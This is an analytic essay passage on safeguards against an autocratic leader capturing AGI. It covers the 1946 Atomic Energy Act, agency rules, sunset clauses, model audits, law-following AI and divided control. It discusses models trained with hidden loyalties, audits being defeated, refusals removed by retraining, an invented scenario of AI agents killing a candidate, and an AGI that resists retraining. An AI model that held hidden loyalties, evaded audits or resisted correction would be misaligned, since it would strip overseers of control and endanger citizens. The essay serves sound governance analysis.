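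Some omissions point the other way. The formula leaves out accidents, including an AGI that escapes everyone's control. If competing companies cut safety tests short, private ownership could make accidents more likely. An extra 3 percent chance of a disaster as bad as permanent autocracy would lower the threshold for *r* from 6 to 3 percent. Governments race too, so the extra risk might be smaller, or even negative.

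The formula also treats every seizure of power as equally bad and equally permanent, but a chief executive who gained control of a country might be less cruel than a dictator, or harder to remove. It leaves out the benefit of delay as well. If a leader needs eight years to capture a company, voters have at least one more election to stop the takeover, so a private AGI would have been useful even if the leader eventually took it.

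Finally, the formula assumes a single company, but there are now several. Suppose that five companies have similar systems and that each has a 30 percent chance of giving in to an autocratic government. If their choices were independent, the chance that at least one gave in would be 83 percent, and the chance that all five did would be about 0.2 percent. In reality they would all face the same threats, so the chance that all five gave in would be higher. A leader who only wants a capable AGI for surveillance and selective enforcement needs one willing supplier and will probably find one. As long as the companies have not merged, private ownership gives much better protection against a leader who wants to keep AGI from judges, journalists and the opposition, because that leader has to capture every company.

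## Which safeguards would outlast a change of government?

A legislature that nationalizes AGI can try to bind the leaders who will inherit it, but Premise 5 holds that no safeguard can bind them well enough. Almost any safeguard looks sensible under the government that adopts it, so a fairer test is to imagine the worst plausible successor and ask who could remove the safeguard, how quickly, and whether the public would notice.

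A safeguard gives little protection if the leader it restrains can remove it without anyone else's agreement. How quickly it can be removed also matters, because courts can take more than a year to rule and voters may have to wait four years for an election. And judges, voters and engineers can resist a change only if they know about it. A safeguard that falls short in one of these ways can still be useful. The law on inspectors general did not stop Trump from firing many of them, but the country soon knew he had.

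### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has put a dangerous new technology under state control before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

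President Truman's White House had resisted strong protection of this kind. It privately dropped its support for an earlier bill, partly because the bill severely limited the president's power to remove commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). In Congress, Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members were torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security.

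The commissioners served five-year terms, and once the system was running, one term ended each year. A new president could therefore choose a majority within about three years without firing anyone.

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either house. The commission had to keep all 18 members "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which could also send its own bills to both houses, a power that no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. It employed about 20 people when the law allowed most committees ten. From 1951, the commission also had to submit some plans to the committee and wait 30 days before carrying them out, which gave Congress time to block them.

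The committee used these powers aggressively. Before confirming John McCone as head of the commission in 1958, it made him promise to run the agency as it wanted, and he later sided with it against President Eisenhower's budget policy. McCone's predecessor, Lewis Strauss, who also advised the president, had withheld some information from the committee on the ground that his advice was confidential. The committee fought him bitterly, and he declined another term, but a committee can't fight for information it doesn't know exists.

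Secrecy kept members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy from learning basic facts about the country's nuclear weapons. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many there were or where they were kept. He joined the joint committee in 1971 to find out, and was shocked at how close it was to the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon. Nearly all its members wanted more nuclear power, so they had become the commission's partners. One of them, Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

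In the 1970s, campaigners objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The advocacy group Common Cause called Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other committees took over parts of its work. An act abolishing the joint committee became law in September 1977.

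The committee was fairly hard to remove. No president could abolish it alone, and Congress took several years to dismantle it, in public. Its decline as a watchdog was much harder to see, because no vote marked the point at which its members became too friendly with the people they oversaw.

The 1946 Act also left the president with the most dangerous powers. He decided at least once a year how much bomb material to make, and he had the last word when the commission and the armed forces disagreed. A similar committee for AGI might know a great deal about the system while the president still decided what the system did. Nixon was president for more than five years while the original committee existed, but plutonium plants could not help him audit his political enemies, so the precedent does not show how an AGI committee would fare against a leader who wanted to entrench himself.

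### Agencies, deadlines and supermajorities

Congress could not simply copy the 1946 Act today. *42 USC 5841* still protects members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the same words, but since *Slaughter* a president can probably fire them anyway. An AGI agency would need an exception like the one the Federal Reserve kept in *Cook*.

After the ruling, the Congressional Research Service described other tools available to Congress. Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must take part before the agency can act. If an agency of five needed four, a president who fired the two members from the opposing party would leave it unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Congress could also require four votes out of five for important decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. The Senate can use its confirmation power to check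 the president only when the president's allies do not control it, and these rules may make the agency slow or unable to act. For AGI, that could mean nobody can approve an urgent security repair.

A quorum rule also binds only people who respect it. Engineers could make it harder to ignore by dividing the passwords needed to start a training run among the members. To bypass the quorum, a president would then have to get the passwords or replace the whole access system, and some staff would know.

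A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, addresses the difficulty of taking power back from a president. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from the agencies that presidents now control. A president who signed a bill giving him power would veto one removing it. If the power expires by itself, either house can end it by not voting to renew it.

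An expiry date on surveillance powers did little to protect Americans until the public knew how the government was using those powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most legislators had little idea of the scale. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, the next deadline helped to force a decision, and in June 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection. The section expired in 2020.

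Deadlines would work less well for a whole AGI project. The legal authority might expire, but the weights would still exist, and few legislators would vote to switch off a system that ran the hospitals. They could more easily let a particular power lapse, such as using AGI to choose whom prosecutors investigate. Even then, a loyal majority can make renewal routine, as Hungary's parliament has done.

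Requiring a supermajority such as two-thirds to amend the constitution strongly protects a safeguard from a leader with 55 percent of the seats, but not from one with 70 percent. Drafters have to guess how large a majority future leaders will have.

### Rules in the model, and audits to check them

An AGI project can also publish limits in the document that sets out how its system should behave, and train the system to follow them. In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that such documents forbid AI from breaking the law, bypassing the project's security or planting hidden loyalties, and that governments rule out using their AI for a party's benefit. Companies can easily adopt or drop such policies, while such laws are hard to pass or repeal.

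A published rule helps only if somebody can check that the system still follows it. Abuse of AI for political ends can look like ordinary work, since a plan for a lawful lobbying campaign and a plan to weaken a court may begin with the same research. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to study logs from many sessions, along with information about each user's duties. But in a captured project, the reviewers would work for the leader and could use the same logs to identify officials who had been asking awkward questions.

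A more basic weakness is that further training on new examples can remove a model's refusals, and technical staff often retrain models in the course of their research. One simple defence is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. If a court, the opposition and an allied government each held a copy of the approved model's fingerprint, the project could not swap in another model without failing their next check. The leader could refuse the check, but the refusal would be visible. Every legitimate update would also change the fingerprint, so each one would need a new audit.

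Forethought says auditors looking for hidden loyalties need to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code behind both, including its change history. It wants researchers to build on a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

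A project director can defeat an audit by restricting access and citing national security as the reason. If there is only one advanced project, nobody outside it will know the latest methods of hiding a loyalty in an AI system, and the AI systems that help with the audit may have the same loyalty as the system they are checking.

### Whose law would a law-following AGI follow?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people who instruct them but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so would benefit their master on balance. In one of the paper's invented cases, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. Law-following agents would refuse, but these agents hack his self-driving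 campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers.

*Law-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would follow the most important rules, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, but could take some legal risks where the law is unclear. It considers the case for such agents strongest in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in government would first have to show that it follows the law.

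Requiring an AGI to refuse unlawful orders would restore part of the check that a state loses when it replaces its staff with machines. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. If every copy of an AGI had the same duty, a leader could not keep asking different copies until one complied.

A law-following AGI would read statutes and court rulings and keep up with changes to them, so its limits would depend on whoever makes and interprets the law. In Seoul in 2024, it would probably have refused to drag lawmakers from their chamber. In Budapest in 2010, it would have helped the government repeal the four-fifths rule, choose constitutional judges and extend the chief prosecutor's term, because parliament had the votes for each step. Law-following AI is therefore a good defence against a self-coup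 but a poor one against executive aggrandizement, which mostly proceeds by changing the law.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of advanced AI. The law may still permit them. A tax inspector may lawfully look for errors in an opposition politician's return. An AGI that checked every opposition politician's returns each night might also be acting lawfully, because legislators never imagined it when they wrote the tax code.

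There are several ways to avoid tying the AGI to captured courts, each with a serious drawback. Its designers could have it follow the law as it stood on a certain date. But an AGI that followed Hungarian law as of 2009 would have refused to apply many good laws passed later, and one that followed the law as of 2025 would have defended Orbán's appointees against Magyar. The AGI could instead judge for itself whether a new law was constitutional, but that would make it, or whoever trained it, a supreme court that nobody had appointed. It could also refuse to act whenever the courts, the legislature and the executive disagreed. That is a sensible rule for a crisis, but it would not restrain a fully captured state, where all three would agree.

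A short list of forbidden acts seems better because it does not depend on who writes the laws. The AGI would never alter a vote count, hide its instructions from auditors or search a candidate's private messages on the government's behalf. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. A leader could still try to evade the list by calling a candidate a terrorist, or could have the system retrained. But it would be hard to explain to engineers why they should remove the rule against altering vote counts, so this safeguard is strongest while humans still do that work.

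### Dividing control

Safeguards inside a single project could all fail if one person took control of it. Forethought advises governments to avoid a centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they build one, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to outright nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the systems the project trains. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no official inside it would have too much power to act alone.

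For the armed forces, the report suggests either giving officers at different levels control of small groups of autonomous weapons or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto them. It also recommends an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. The weapons need to come from several manufacturers that use AI from different projects. If the manufacturers all used the same AGI to design their products, one hidden loyalty could spread to every supplier.

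A leader would need time to undo a division between several laboratories, because merging them means moving staff, computers and contracts, and people would notice. But a president who already appoints the head of every laboratory may not need to merge them to control them.

The leader might quickly cut off access to AGI for courts, legislatures and opposition parties, but the judges and politicians who lost it would have every reason to complain. The leader could less visibly give them a worse version, so they would need to compare its answers with those of the government's system. Because not everything can be shared, Forethought would give political strategy tools to all parties and usually to the public, release hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, and limit weapons research to a few government bodies that monitor each other.

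Allies could hold part of the control over an AGI. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent, and Britain did give its consent before Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which largely ended the sharing of atomic research with Britain. Britain had little to bargain with, because the bombs and the plants were in America, and in January 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted.

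An ally of an AGI power would be in a stronger position if it controlled the machines needed to make the project's advanced chips or held a working copy of the AGI. Neither would stop a leader from using the system already running in their own country. A chip embargo takes effect slowly, as old computers wear out and rivals move ahead, but the ally could use its copy of the AGI to help the leader's opponents straight away.

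### What laboratories and governments have adopted

By December 2026 some of these ideas were in use, mostly in weaker forms. *Law-Following AI* noted early in 2025 that OpenAI's published rules already told its models to comply with applicable laws, and that Anthropic's rules steered Claude away from illegal activity. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that forbids it from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic itself asks. This is close to what Forethought recommended, but it is still a company policy that Anthropic or a new owner could change.

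The outside audits in the September accord are voluntary too. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers named "lawlessness" as a tendency that could make a model dangerous.

Contracts have been tested harder than the other safeguards. Forethought considered terms of service especially promising because a government cannot change them alone. Anthropic kept its terms despite the Pentagon's demand, but the Pentagon could punish the company and buy from another supplier. The Pentagon's new contract language, "any lawful use", seems compatible with law-following AI, since a system that refused only illegal orders would satisfy it. But federal employees must already accept the president's reading of the law. If the government applied the same rule to its AI systems, the president's lawyers would decide which uses were lawful.

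Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they would still help, partly because many leaders are opportunists who would never plan to seize power but might do so if it were easy. Hungary gives this some support, since Fidesz might have behaved differently if the old electoral rules had given it 55 percent of the seats instead of two-thirds. Safeguards that barely interfere with everyday work are also harder to remove, because a leader has no innocent excuse for dropping them.

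### Rules that bind reformers too

A rule strong enough to stop a future autocrat will also stop an honest government that wants to repair the damage a previous autocrat did. If Magyar had won only an ordinary majority, Orbán's cardinal laws, which only a supermajority can change, would have stopped him from undoing much of the old system.

The people writing early rules for AGI would also know very little about it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the U.S. Congress admitted that nobody could yet determine the social effects of atomic energy, and that any law would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The strongest technical safeguard would be an AGI that resisted all attempts to retrain it. That would frustrate an autocrat, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting any mistakes the designers had made.

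As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the government turns autocratic during the project's life, and that a lock would stop half of such governments from misusing the AGI. The lock would then prevent a disaster in 7.5 percent of cases and obstruct an honest government in 85 percent, so it is worth having if the disaster is more than about 11 times as bad as the obstruction. Permanent autocracy is easily that much worse than a few months' delay. But the lock may not be worth having if it also prevents honest governments from rebuilding the courts, since that could make autocracy more likely.

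This suggests that limits on what the AGI may do should be harder to change than the choice of who runs it. A ban on using AGI against election candidates would hinder an autocrat a great deal and an honest reformer very little. Guaranteeing a particular director's term until 2037 could instead hinder the reformer and help the autocrat, depending on the director's loyalties.

Requiring a delay instead of a larger majority also helps. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under a similar rule, a government could still remove AGI safeguards if it won another election. Orbán would have passed that test in 2014, but he would have had to campaign without the powers he was asking for. The rule would also have to cover election law, or a leader could rewrite that law to favor himself in the intervening election.

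None of these safeguards closes the gap by itself, but premise 5 is too strong if it means that they achieve nothing. They fail in different ways, so a leader facing several of them would have to take several separate steps, some slow and some public. The ratings below are judgments that assume an American-style leader who controls the executive and has an ordinary majority in the legislature.

| Safeguard | Who can remove it? | How quickly? | Would the public notice? |
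|---|---|---|---|
| Agency heads with protected terms | The president alone, unless courts grant an exception | A day | Yes |
| Quorum and cross-party voting rules | The legislature and president together | Months | Yes |
| Legislative committee with a right to information | The legislature can abolish it; the executive can withhold information | Months to abolish, a day to start withholding | Abolition yes, withholding often not |
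| Sunset clause | A majority that keeps renewing the power | At each deadline | Yes, though renewal may seem routine |
| Constitutional supermajority | A party with enough seats, which this leader lacks | Not before another election | Yes |
| Published rules for the model | Whoever controls its training | Days or weeks | Only if outsiders can test it |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Whoever controls access to the project | A day | Yes, if the auditors may speak |
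| Law-following AI | Whoever controls its training, or the lawmakers and judges who define the law | Weeks by retraining, years by changing the law | New laws yes, retraining probably not |
| Several separate projects | An executive with the money or legal power to merge them | Months or years | Yes |
| Allies who hold chip supplies or a copy of the AGI | The allies themselves; the leader can only replace what they supply | Years | Yes |
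| Access for courts and opposition | The project's director | Hours | Yes if access ends, perhaps not if quality falls |
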